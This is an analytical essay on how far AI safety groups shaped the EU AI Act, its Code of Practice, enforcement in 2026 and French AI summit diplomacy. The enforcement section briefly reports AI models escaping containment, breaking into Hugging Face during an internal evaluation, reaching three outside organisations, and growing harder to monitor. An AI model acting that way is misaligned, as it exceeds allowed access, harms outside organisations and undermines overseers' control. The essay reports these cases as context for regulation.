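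On 20 November, the Commission and Parliament put forward a text with a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An American executive order had used the same figure three weeks earlier, so the drafters may have copied it. According to Wang, the final talks in December lowered the threshold to 10²⁵. This change is more interesting because a lower threshold brings in more models, and it came at the end of a month in which the pressure was mostly for weaker rules. By Wang's account, only GPT-4 was above the new threshold at the time. A dated memo from a safety group asking for 10²⁵ would be valuable evidence of influence.

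### Berlin and Paris accept the deal

EU governments still had to approve the deal of 9 December. Macron criticised it within days, warning that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four countries with more than 35 percent of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy have about 47 percent, so they needed only one more country. Without Germany, the other two would have needed several more.

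Germany's choice was therefore decisive, and KIRA was right to concentrate on Berlin. The digital ministry, run by the business-friendly Free Democrats, had held out longest. At the end of January 2024, its minister, Volker Wissing, announced that Germany would agree. France also dropped its opposition, after pressing for the law to be applied in a way that would protect trade secrets. The 27 ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February.

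KIRA had urged the government to accept the deal, but in its Lobbyregister entry it names no official it persuaded and claims no credit for the result. The government had other good reasons to agree. Aleph Alpha and Mistral were below the threshold for the heaviest duties, so the deal burdened them much less than Parliament's text would have. Rejecting it would also have killed the entire Act shortly before the European elections, and Germany would have taken much of the blame.

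### Eleven requests and the final text

*FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) sets out what the Future of Life Institute wanted from the trilogue, including draft clauses. Brakel and Uuk wrote it in July 2023, after the Council and Parliament had fixed their positions and five months before the deal. The table compares its main requests on general-purpose AI with Articles 51 to 56 of the Act and the definitions those articles depend on.

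| Request of July 2023 | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Put the duties in the law itself and not in a later Commission act | Articles 53 and 55 contain the duties; Article 56 leaves the details to a code | Adopted |
| No way out for providers that rule out high-risk uses | The articles contain no such exemption | Adopted |
| Cover risks to "society as a whole" | Articles 51 and 55 depend on "systemic risk", and its definition includes these words | Adopted |
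| The same duties for all general-purpose AI | Article 53 applies to all models; Article 55 adds duties only for those with systemic risk | Partly adopted |
| Technical documentation, also for open-source models | Article 53 requires it but exempts most open models | Partly adopted |
| Automatic logs, and a way for users to report dangerous events | Article 55 makes providers track and report serious incidents, for systemic-risk models only | Partly adopted |
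| Tell the regulator about planned releases | Article 52 gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission once they know a model will reach the threshold | Partly adopted |
| An independent AI Office that consults civil society | The AI Office belongs to the Commission; Article 56 lets civil society help with the code | Partly adopted |
| Checks on customers and how they use the model | No such duty | Refused |
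| Assessment by an outside body before release | Article 55 lets providers run their own evaluations | Refused |
| Access to models for vetted researchers | No such right | Refused |

Of the institute's eleven requests, three were adopted, five were partly adopted and three were refused. That is a respectable result for a small office, but it is weaker evidence of the institute's influence than it seems, because all three adopted requests had other sponsors. Parliament had already written duties into the law and deleted the way out of them in June, a month before the paper. The phrase "society as a whole" may have come from the EU's Digital Services Act, which Brakel and Uuk cite as the model for their wording, although it looks like a direct borrowing from their paper. They also wanted the phrase in the rules for high-risk systems, not in those for a separate class of models.

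The definition of general-purpose AI has the same problem. The Act's definition covers a model however its provider places it on the market and requires that the model can do a range of "distinct" tasks. Both ideas are in the institute's draft, but Brakel and Uuk describe that draft as a combination of the Council's and Parliament's versions, so its close match with the Act does not show that the institute shaped the definition. The Act also regulates models, where the institute had written "systems". The Centre for Future Generations notes that the Act regulates models only in its general-purpose chapter.

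The refusals are more informative. The institute's most demanding request was for assessment by an outside body, and the companies fought hardest against outside checks. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft asked the governments to delete references to independent experts, and the US government suggested that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. The institute lost this point entirely, which fits the sceptics' expectation that safety groups win only where no powerful company objects.

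That explanation fits customer checks less well. Brakel and Uuk could cite both Microsoft and OpenAI in support of some version of these checks, but the negotiators still left them out. A likelier reason is that neither the Council nor Parliament had included them in its text, and trilogue negotiators mostly choose between the positions already in front of them. The institute's paper came too late to change those positions.

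Two important features of the final rules were not in the paper. Brakel and Uuk did not ask for a computing threshold and argued against splitting general-purpose AI into classes, since a company might then change its business model to avoid the stricter class. They also did not want the exemption for open models. That exemption was a partial success for Mistral and for LAION, which had asked for proportionate duties. It does not cover models with systemic risk, and developers of other open models must still respect copyright law and summarise their training data.

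### How much influence this was

The Future of Life Institute had good access. It had staff in Brussels from the start, detailed legal wording, and a favourable witness in the office of a politician who disagreed with it. Some of its requests were also adopted, as the table indicates, though these were mostly requests it shared with others. The institute most plausibly made a difference in 2021 and early 2022, when few people in Brussels were asking for rules on general-purpose AI, officials had not yet taken a position, and one early request could still have changed what they worked on. The evidence for this is the order of events, and the Slovenian draft shows how little control the institute had over what officials did with the idea.

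By 2023 its effect was probably small. Chatbots were in the news every day, the AI Now and Mozilla coalition was making similar demands, and MEPs were ready to resist the companies without prompting. In the November crisis, Parliament's negotiators did more to save binding rules than any non-profit, because they could refuse to make a deal. This is roughly what the optimists' theory predicts.

The evidence partly supports the critics' view. The Act includes a computing threshold and tests for dangerous capabilities, as they would expect, but Microsoft also asked for a threshold, and the best-known safety group in Brussels did not. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that talk of existential risk helped technology companies by giving their executives access to top politicians. The executives did get those meetings, but Google, Microsoft and Meta spent two years trying to remove or weaken the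 duties that the safety groups supported.

There is much less evidence that strictly continental groups shaped the rules. The Future of Life Institute is American, and the French groups were only starting or did not yet exist. That leaves mainly The Future Society and KIRA. Even a campaign group with other priorities cited The Future Society's estimate of ten affected providers. KIRA had some access in Berlin, and Germany voted as KIRA wanted, but nothing published so far suggests that Germany would have voted differently without it.

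## Did they shape how the rules are applied?

Article 56 of the AI Act leaves the details of the duties for general-purpose AI to a Code of Practice. When work on the Code began in the summer of 2024, CeSIA, SaferAI and KIRA already had staff who could follow it. For most of the continental groups, the Code was the first chance to take part in making EU rules from the start.

### Who wrote the Code

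On 30 July 2024, the AI Office invited organisations to join. The participants formed a plenary with four working groups, which met online for three rounds of drafting, according to the European Commission. The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs, who led the groups and wrote the text.

They published the first draft in November 2024 and gave participants two weeks to comment. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* reports 354 written submissions in response. A second draft followed in December and a third in March 2025. The final text came out on 10 July, ten weeks after the deadline in the Act.

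One working group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three wrote the chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) lists the chairs of these three groups as Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch MEP. Of the six vice-chairs, only Daniel Privitera, KIRA's director, came from a continental safety group. Markus Anderljung came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Marta Ziosi from Oxford and Anka Reuel from Stanford, while Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl had worked for Britain's safety institute.

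The list strongly supports critics who think the agenda comes from Britain and California. But the AI Office had a reason to look abroad. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes that three MEPs had questioned the international expertise of the working group leaders before the office announced the names.

Privitera's post gave him a far better chance to influence the text than a meeting with an official would have, because vice-chairs read the submissions and helped write it. It is still hard to tell what he changed, because 13 people wrote the drafts together and the drafts don't show who proposed which sentence.

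The groups without a post had to rely on submissions and meetings. SaferAI's main idea, that a company should set measurable limits on risk before it needs them, resembles a central part of the safety chapter. Companies that sign must define levels of risk in advance, say which they would accept, and explain what they will do if a model exceeds those. However, many of the same companies had promised something similar at the Seoul summit in May 2024, so the drafters did not need SaferAI to suggest it.

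CeSIA's claim that the Code includes its recommendations "verbatim" is also hard to assess, because other submissions may have contained the same wording. The first draft alone drew hundreds of submissions, and organisations that work together a lot, as the safety groups do, often share wording.

The Code restored part of what the safety groups had lost in the Act, which lets providers run their own evaluations. Companies that sign the final Code must also have independent evaluators assess their most advanced models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. These exceptions are wide, and a company can avoid the commitment altogether by not signing.

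### How the list of systemic risks changed

The Act requires providers to assess systemic risks but defines them only in general terms, so the drafters had to decide which ones every signatory must examine. A company has to devise tests for discrimination and report the results to the AI Office if that risk is mandatory, but can ignore it if it is optional.

Fortune traced the treatment of discrimination and manipulation through the three drafts. The table adds the final text, and loss of control for comparison.

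| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Manipulation and threats to democracy | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Required | Required, including disinformation | Required |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Required | Required, but disinformation no longer named | Required |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Harmful manipulation required; other risks to democracy optional | Required |
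| Final text, July 2025 | Not on the fixed list, but providers must consider fundamental rights when looking for further risks | Harmful manipulation required; democracy treated like fundamental rights | Required |

Google and Microsoft had pressed for the change on discrimination. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory with the German group LobbyControl, quotes papers that the two companies sent to EU governments. Both companies asked, in identical words, for assessing the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become optional, and the third draft made this change.

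Rights groups objected that the Code now had two classes of risk and put risks to rights in the lower one. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which campaigns for free expression, pointed out that providers had to consider a risk to rights only if it was reasonably foreseeable, and that they would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. In late March 2025, politicians who had negotiated the Act, led by Brando Benifei, complained to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. They called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow an agreed law through a code.

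Both sides could quote the Act's definition of systemic risk. It begins with a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Read strictly, this covers help with building a biological weapon but not ordinary discrimination, since a weak model can reject women's job applications as easily as a strong one. However, the definition also names harm to fundamental rights. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, which Benifei (2025) and others signed, argued that the drafters had confused how a model is classified with what its provider must assess. According to the letter, a model's capabilities decide whether it belongs in the class with systemic risk, and the provider of any model in that class must assess all the risks it poses to society.

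The lawmakers got some of what they wanted. Schaake told Fortune that the drafters looked forward to further discussion as they finished the Code, and the final text requires providers to consider fundamental rights and democracy. But it lists only four risks that providers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Most of these have long been priorities for AI safety groups.

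Rights groups lost ground while the safety groups' concerns stayed on the list, which is close to what the critics predicted. But there is no sign that safety groups asked for discrimination to be moved down. Companies did, and they had an obvious motive. Leading developers were already testing whether their models could help with weapons and hacking under their own safety policies, so a list made up mainly of such risks added little to their costs. Safety groups may have kept their concerns on the list partly because the companies did not mind including them.

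### A separate room for the companies

Corporate Europe Observatory also examined the drafting process and found that companies had much better access than everyone else. Model developers attended their own workshops with the chairs. About half of the firms reportedly invited were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The other 350 or so organisations took part in large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance through an app, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, and could respond to a speaker only with emojis. The Commission had promised to share the minutes of the company workshops with everyone, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it did not. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft. Van der Geest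 said officials told participants there that only minor changes were still possible.

Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Developers were heavily outnumbered among the participants, but they were not heavily outweighed in their access to the chairs.

Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act had not obliged the AI Office to include civil society. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said the Commission's wish to be friendly to innovation was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech". So safety groups and rights groups mostly agreed about the process, but safety groups had one advantage, since several of the drafters came from their field.

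The report is limited as evidence on the final Code. Corporate Europe Observatory published it on 30 April 2025, more than two months before the final text, so it covers the third draft. It also relies heavily on anonymous participants who were unhappy with the process. But the two companies' papers and the change in the draft are documentary evidence, and they show influence better than anything the safety groups have published about their own role.

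The dispute over copyright also probably drew some of the companies' opposition away from the safety provisions. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had pushed back on outside evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to" the fight over copyright. The drafters replaced a duty to check the copyright status of other people's data sets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about it. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter of the finished Code, and Meta did not sign any of the Code.

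The Commission and the national governments' AI Board then confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that sign get a lighter administrative burden, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. They also discuss how to apply the Code in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, which gives them another regular meeting with officials.

### Effective altruism in the AI Office

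The AI Office had trouble finding staff from the start. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* complained that, after more than 100 days, the Office had neither a head of its AI safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. The think tank cited Britain's institute as an example because it had quickly recruited people with experience at leading AI companies. The Commission eventually followed the advice and filled both posts. MLex's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* reported the first appointment, and Mätzler mentions the second. However, any new office would have needed people in those jobs.

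The background of the unit's other staff has caused more argument. Bertuzzi (March 2026) wrote in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* that many officials in the safety unit have links to effective altruism. He described the movement as competing with a tradition of AI ethics based on human rights, and said the movement's focus on catastrophe held "increasing sway". MLex, a news service for lawyers and companies, labelled the article as comment.

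If Bertuzzi is right, people shaped by the same movement as the safety groups now have a say in what the Commission asks of AI companies. Lobbyists can only make requests, but an official who drafts questions for OpenAI decides whether they concern the security of its servers or bias in its answers, and may do so without consulting anyone outside the Commission.

But a "link" could mean anything from giving away a tenth of one's salary and planning a career around the movement's ideas to having once taken a course that one of its donors paid for. Those donors financed much of the early training in AI safety, so an office that wanted people able to test dangerous models would have hired some with such links even if nobody there cared about effective altruism.

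Commission staff writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 guessed that about two dozen people in all the EU institutions were effective altruists or close to it. The safety unit has a little over 40 staff, so even if all two dozen worked there, which is very unlikely, they would make up just over half of it. "Many" must therefore include people with looser ties, or the guess was too low.

Virkkunen later gave some information about the unit in answer to the Polish MEP Piotr Müller, who had asked whether the EU had enough experts to enforce its rules. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That is reassuring about their competence, but it doesn't contradict Bertuzzi, because a cybersecurity expert can also be an effective altruist.

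Showing that these links affect enforcement would require finding decisions that officials without them would have made differently. The Commission's public position gives little sign that catastrophic risks have displaced all other concerns. *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026) quotes the Commission's July 2026 list of systemic risks, which adds "threats to fundamental rights" to the four risks in the Code. It is harder to determine how much staff time each risk gets.

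### The attempt to delay the Act

While the drafters were finishing the Code, companies were trying to postpone the AI Act. On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission would not promise a general grace period at that point, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Rights and consumer groups replied six days later in 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025).

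By November the Commission had changed its mind about the deadline for high-risk systems. It proposed a delay in the Digital Omnibus, arguing that companies could not comply because the technical standards were late. CeSIA pointed out that Article 41 of the Act already allowed the Commission to write temporary "common specifications" where standards were missing, so it could have filled the gap without moving the deadline. CeSIA also warned that one delay would encourage requests for others.

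Parliament and the governments nearly failed to pass the delay in time. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that a trilogue meant to settle it in the spring of 2026 broke up after hours of talks. The main dispute was over industrial products. Parliament's centre-right, supported by Germany, wanted machinery and medical devices to follow their own product-safety laws instead of the AI Act. The centre-left and several governments refused.

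The German government was also divided. Chancellor Friedrich Merz had called EU rules a "corset" on industrial AI. The day before the trilogue, his coalition partners in the Bundestag, the Social Democrats, sent their colleagues in Brussels a letter marked "VERY URGENT!" asking them to resist. German party politics and the interests of machine builders are enough to explain the breakdown without any contribution from AI safety groups.

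Before the old deadline of 2 August 2026, the negotiators reached a deal that postponed the high-risk rules. CeSIA and the rights groups behind Amnesty International's *Open Letter* lost on this point. But not every change favoured industry. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) notes that the law cut the grace period for existing systems to start marking AI-generated content from six months to three. The law also confirmed the AI Office as supervisor of AI systems built by the maker of the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. A developer that builds a chatbot on its own model will mostly deal with the AI Office instead of 27 national authorities.

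The delay law therefore left the dates for the general-purpose rules unchanged and gave the rules a stronger enforcer. The safety groups had wanted to keep those dates, but they deserve little credit for the outcome, because the Commission's proposal had never included a delay for these rules. The Commission made the important choice internally, between July and November 2025. The rules had started to apply that August and most of the large developers had just signed the Code, so a delay would have meant undoing a system that was already running.

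Events in 2026 made a late attack on the rules less likely. Within days of the failed trilogue, Parliament invited Anthropic to a hearing on the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. The company had already briefed the Commission on those abilities. Pour Demain's Farrell used the occasion to argue that the Act gave the EU a legal power Britain lacked, since the British institute tests models only with the companies' consent. He recommended that the EU and Britain combine their strengths. His argument was timely, but Mythos had already made officials worry about such models.

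### Enforcement since August 2026

On 9 July 2026, CeSIA and six other European organisations sent an open letter to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, asking the Commission to enforce the rules on general-purpose models diligently. The Commission could start enforcing them about three weeks later. CERNAI, a research centre in Pavia whose director signed the letter, says the letter asked the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk. Other signatories included Bengio, who had helped write the Code; Benifei, who had negotiated the Act; and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell.

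The signatories had reason to worry. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began. Each company it supervises can put more people than that on a single model.

The AI Office still acted fairly fast, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices") reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine.

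Safety groups had been asking the question about outside evaluators for years. But the same round included many more requests about copyright, which suggests the office was not interested only in catastrophe.

It is doubtful whether the letter affected the timing. The AI Office had spent a year preparing with the companies and would have looked weak if it had then done nothing. After the signatories sent the letter, news also broke that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall") that by September a Commission spokesman was telling journalists it was "high time" for the companies to get their house in order, and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

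OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and made formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The companies had to report every case in which a model got out of its containment, explain whether the EU was affected, and describe what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

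Some of the questions in these binding requests came from the Act's Scientific Panel, which has unusually clear ties to safety groups. The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026, in a personal capacity. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, a continental group.

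Rights groups have a weaker position. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe co-chairs the Advisory Forum, but she shares the post with a company executive, and the forum only gives advice. It also started late. Thirty-five organisations and researchers complained in the spring of 2026 that the AI Office had still not set it up, seven months after applications closed. They said the delay had left discussion of the Omnibus to a small group dominated by industry.

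The panel's role is good evidence that the regulator used its advice, but weaker evidence that the advice changed what the regulator did. After two such incidents, any competent regulator would have asked how many others there had been. The panel's members may have made the questions more precise, which would matter if a company were trying to avoid answering them.

A legal problem could limit what the AI Office does with the answers. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and OpenAI's models escaped during an internal evaluation. Lawyers quoted by Constantin therefore think the Act does not cover the incident. Farrell had taken a broader view in the spring, arguing that the duty to manage systemic risk covers a model's entire life, including training, if the company plans to sell it in the EU. The safety groups have always warned of something close to a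 model escaping from a laboratory and attacking other companies. On the lawyers' reading, the EU's main law on such models would not apply if this happened before the model went on sale.

Some politicians already think enforcement is too weak. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, who wanted lighter rules than the Future of Life Institute did in 2022, now says enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. The hacking incidents probably did more to change his position than any briefing did.

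By early December 2026, the Commission had announced requests for information, but no fines under the rules for general-purpose AI and no orders to change or withdraw a model. In their November letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to make sure that stronger steps follow the requests, including model evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The Commission risks little by sending questions, but ordering an American company to take a model off the market would risk a conflict with Washington. None of these groups has much influence over whether the Commission accepts that risk.

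## Did they change French summit diplomacy?

A French president can host a summit and propose a declaration without a vote in parliament or the consent of the 26 other EU governments, so outside advice could change French diplomacy faster than it could change an EU law. Macron has hosted two large international meetings on AI. The one in February 2025 was mostly about investment and the public benefits of AI, and the one in November 2026 was about the dangers of the most advanced models. French safety groups tried to influence both.

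### The AI Action Summit of February 2025

Britain organised the Bletchley Park summit around safety, and South Korea kept safety at the centre in Seoul. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and invited governments from all over the world. Clara Chappaz, then the French minister for AI, explained the choice to a parliamentary committee a month later (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2025). She said the government had wanted a very broad summit, covering science, culture and the economy, because a technology this powerful should not be left to a few large companies and should also benefit countries with no AI industry.

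That argument is reasonable, because most governments will never supervise a leading AI developer and would gain little from a summit on how to do so. But France also wanted to attract investment. Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI infrastructure, and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €200 billion European plan. Chappaz listed three international results: a joint declaration, a €400 million foundation called Current AI to support open AI projects, and a coalition to reduce AI's environmental impact. None of them was specifically about dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

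About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the declaration. It called for AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. Its other priorities included access for poorer countries, jobs, competition and the environment. On the risks of advanced models, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but added no new ones.

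The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, for different reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned in his summit speech against foreign rules that "tighten screws" on American technology companies. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, an expert comment from the University of Oxford, suggests that Washington may also have seen ideological bias in words such as "inclusive". The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. However, Chappaz said British officials had been closely involved in preparing the summit.

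Safety researchers were disappointed. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told a columnist whose article appeared in the Taipei Times (2025) that the vague pledges were "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration". He thought the summit should at least have addressed the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and published the month before. The columnist also called for mandatory safety tests with published results, a deadline for binding international law, and capability thresholds to trigger further audits.

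The British defence think tank RUSI was just as critical of the event itself. According to its *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, participating organisations had to use hotels around Paris to present their work on security threats and company safety policies, and the organisers put discussion of the safety report in a back room. An opening speaker dismissed existential risk as science fiction. RUSI also found notably little discussion of harms AI is already causing. This is some evidence against the view that talk of catastrophe crowds out those harms, since the summit gave little attention to either.

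### Round tables, a symposium and eleven citations

CeSIA had spent months preparing for the summit. It organised the Turing Dialogues, a series of round tables that became an official side event. According to CeSIA, the participants included the OECD, Mistral, Mozilla, the Canadian AI institute Mila, and three French public bodies: the data-protection authority CNIL, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the testing laboratory LNE. This was very good access for an organisation less than a year old.

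CeSIA also co-organised a symposium in Paris with Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dan Nechita, who had led the European Parliament's technical negotiations on the AI Act. Everyone on the panel was interested in red lines, meaning AI uses or capabilities that should be prohibited everywhere.

CeSIA's third route was a consultation of experts for the summit's organisers. CeSIA says the final report cited its contribution 11 times. This suggests that the report's writers found the contribution useful, but they did not write the declaration. They also had some connection to AI safety, because The Future Society helped run the consultation. It is unclear from the citations whether the organisers read those pages, or whether other contributors made the same points.

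The declaration contains no red lines, thresholds or duty to test models, so it does not include CeSIA's main idea. The Future of Life Institute (2024) had published recommendations in French for the summit in November 2024, including separate advice for the United States and for AI safety institutes, but it had no more success. Diplomats routinely thank previous hosts, so the declaration's favourable mention of Bletchley and Seoul is weak evidence that the groups influenced it.

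The French state did take AI cybersecurity seriously at the time. ANSSI ran an exercise on it as part of the summit and later published the participants' main concerns and recommendations (ANSSI, 2025). France had also announced INESIA shortly before the summit. Officials could therefore become interested in AI security through the government's existing work on cyberattacks, without first accepting the safety groups' arguments about loss of control.

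### From Paris to the United Nations

CeSIA kept working on red lines after the summit, organising the Global Call for AI Red Lines with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Russell founded. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the call on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly's high-level week. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines with strong enforcement by the end of 2026. CeSIA (2025) argued in its press release that separate national rules could not manage a technology that crosses borders.

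More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations backed the Call at its launch. By mid-2026 its website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, listed more than 300 people and 90 organisations, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. This is impressive support for such small groups to have gathered, but the campaign needed serving ministers, because the signatures of former ones don't commit a government to anything.

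The Call covers dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment but does not specify the red lines. Critics on the forum LessWrong pointed this out. Segerie agreed that the next step was to propose concrete lines and said he had just run a workshop to rank candidates. Leaving the lines unspecified probably made it easier to collect signatures, since an economist worried about jobs and a biologist worried about pandemics could support the same text. Diplomats negotiating a ban on AI that helps people make biological weapons, by contrast, would have to settle how much help is too much, how to measure it, and who may inspect the model.

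Two days after the launch, the UN Security Council debated AI. Segerie wrote that almost all its members favoured regulation or red lines, and that diplomats had never discussed the principle so openly at such a high level. But the ban that Secretary-General António Guterres asked for was on weapons that kill without human control. Fast Company (2025) reported that China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, also called for preventing such weapons and for keeping AI under human control.

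Guterres had been asking since 2023 for a treaty on these weapons by 2026, so the Call cannot explain his request. Counting it as support for the Call also confuses two proposals, because a ban on autonomous weapons restricts what armies may use, whereas most of the safety groups' proposed lines restrict what AI developers may build or release. The United States rejected centralised international control of AI altogether. As a permanent member of the Security Council, it can veto any binding decision, however many other members speak in favour of red lines.

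The campaign continued at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. CeSIA helped run a workshop there on defining and governing unacceptable risks. Its newsletter about the summit was titled *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"), a joke about the seven themes, called chakras, into which India had divided the programme.

In September 2026, the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the closest thing to an official response from a group of governments. It was a call for control of the most advanced models, supported by von der Leyen and the leaders of more than 20 countries. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, the leaders asked companies for more transparency, safety tests before deployment and independent evaluations, and proposed considering an international oversight body.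 They did not propose any specific prohibitions.

Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Ireland and Denmark were among the supporters, but France was not. Le Monde Informatique cautions that France's absence doesn't prove it was opposed, and the French minister for AI had not commented. Still, CeSIA had been lobbying in Paris for more than two years by then, and France has more well-known safety groups than Ireland or Denmark. If such groups were the main reason governments support safety measures, France should have been one of the first to sign. The sceptics' explanation, that governments follow their own interests, fits this episode better.

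### The Paris Call of November 2026

Seven weeks later, France had its own declaration. On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, Macron brought together around 50 people at the Élysée and by video. They included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, the president of Microsoft, and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) had reported beforehand that Macron was also inviting European AI researchers and practitioners.

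The result was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists those who signed that day:

- six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
- ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs;
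- four civil-society organisations: SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Bengio's research organisation LawZero, and Ifri, a French institute of international relations.

The next day, the list of signatories in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and dropped Sakana AI. France had thus won over Britain and Japan, which had not joined the Finnish initiative at its launch. Germany and Spain had joined that initiative but are missing from both lists of Paris signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States did not sign, despite Bessent's presence, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

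The signatories made three main commitments. The first is to create a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format so that people can compare them.

Under the second commitment, companies will comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers will disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They will also build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

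The third is to share warnings. Governments and companies will exchange timely information on serious cyber incidents and cases where an AI system escapes control, and consider whether they need a new body for this. Governments will also give whistleblowers confidential ways to report systemic risks.

CeSIA said the Paris Call lacked teeth, and the text supports this criticism because it sets no deadline, no penalty and no common limit on risk. Its promise on outside evaluation applies only "where appropriate" and must be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives an outside evaluator one week with each new model could therefore argue that one week is enough. Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI had already accepted a firmer commitment to independent evaluation when they signed the EU's Code of Practice.

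However, the Paris Call may go further than the AI Act in one respect, because its promise to build shutdown mechanisms expressly covers training and internal use, while some lawyers think the Act does not apply before a model's release. The promise is voluntary, but it addresses the gap that OpenAI's models exposed when they broke into Hugging Face.

### What the groups had asked for

On 24 September, six weeks before the Paris meeting, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect published a joint list of requests. AI Safety Connect organises meetings on AI safety at summits and the UN. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded The Future Society, signed the Paris Call on behalf of AI Safety Connect. The table compares the requests in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) with the Paris Call. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

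| Request of September 2026 | Paris Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit recursive self-improvement until it is safe, with a common threshold that outsiders verify | No mention of self-improvement and no threshold | Absent |
| Clarify who is liable for harm | Governments recognise that laws need to clarify responsibility for large-scale damage | Partly adopted |
| An independent authority with the power to enforce rules, also for models that companies use internally | National authorities oversee standards throughout a model's life; no new authority or powers | Partly adopted |
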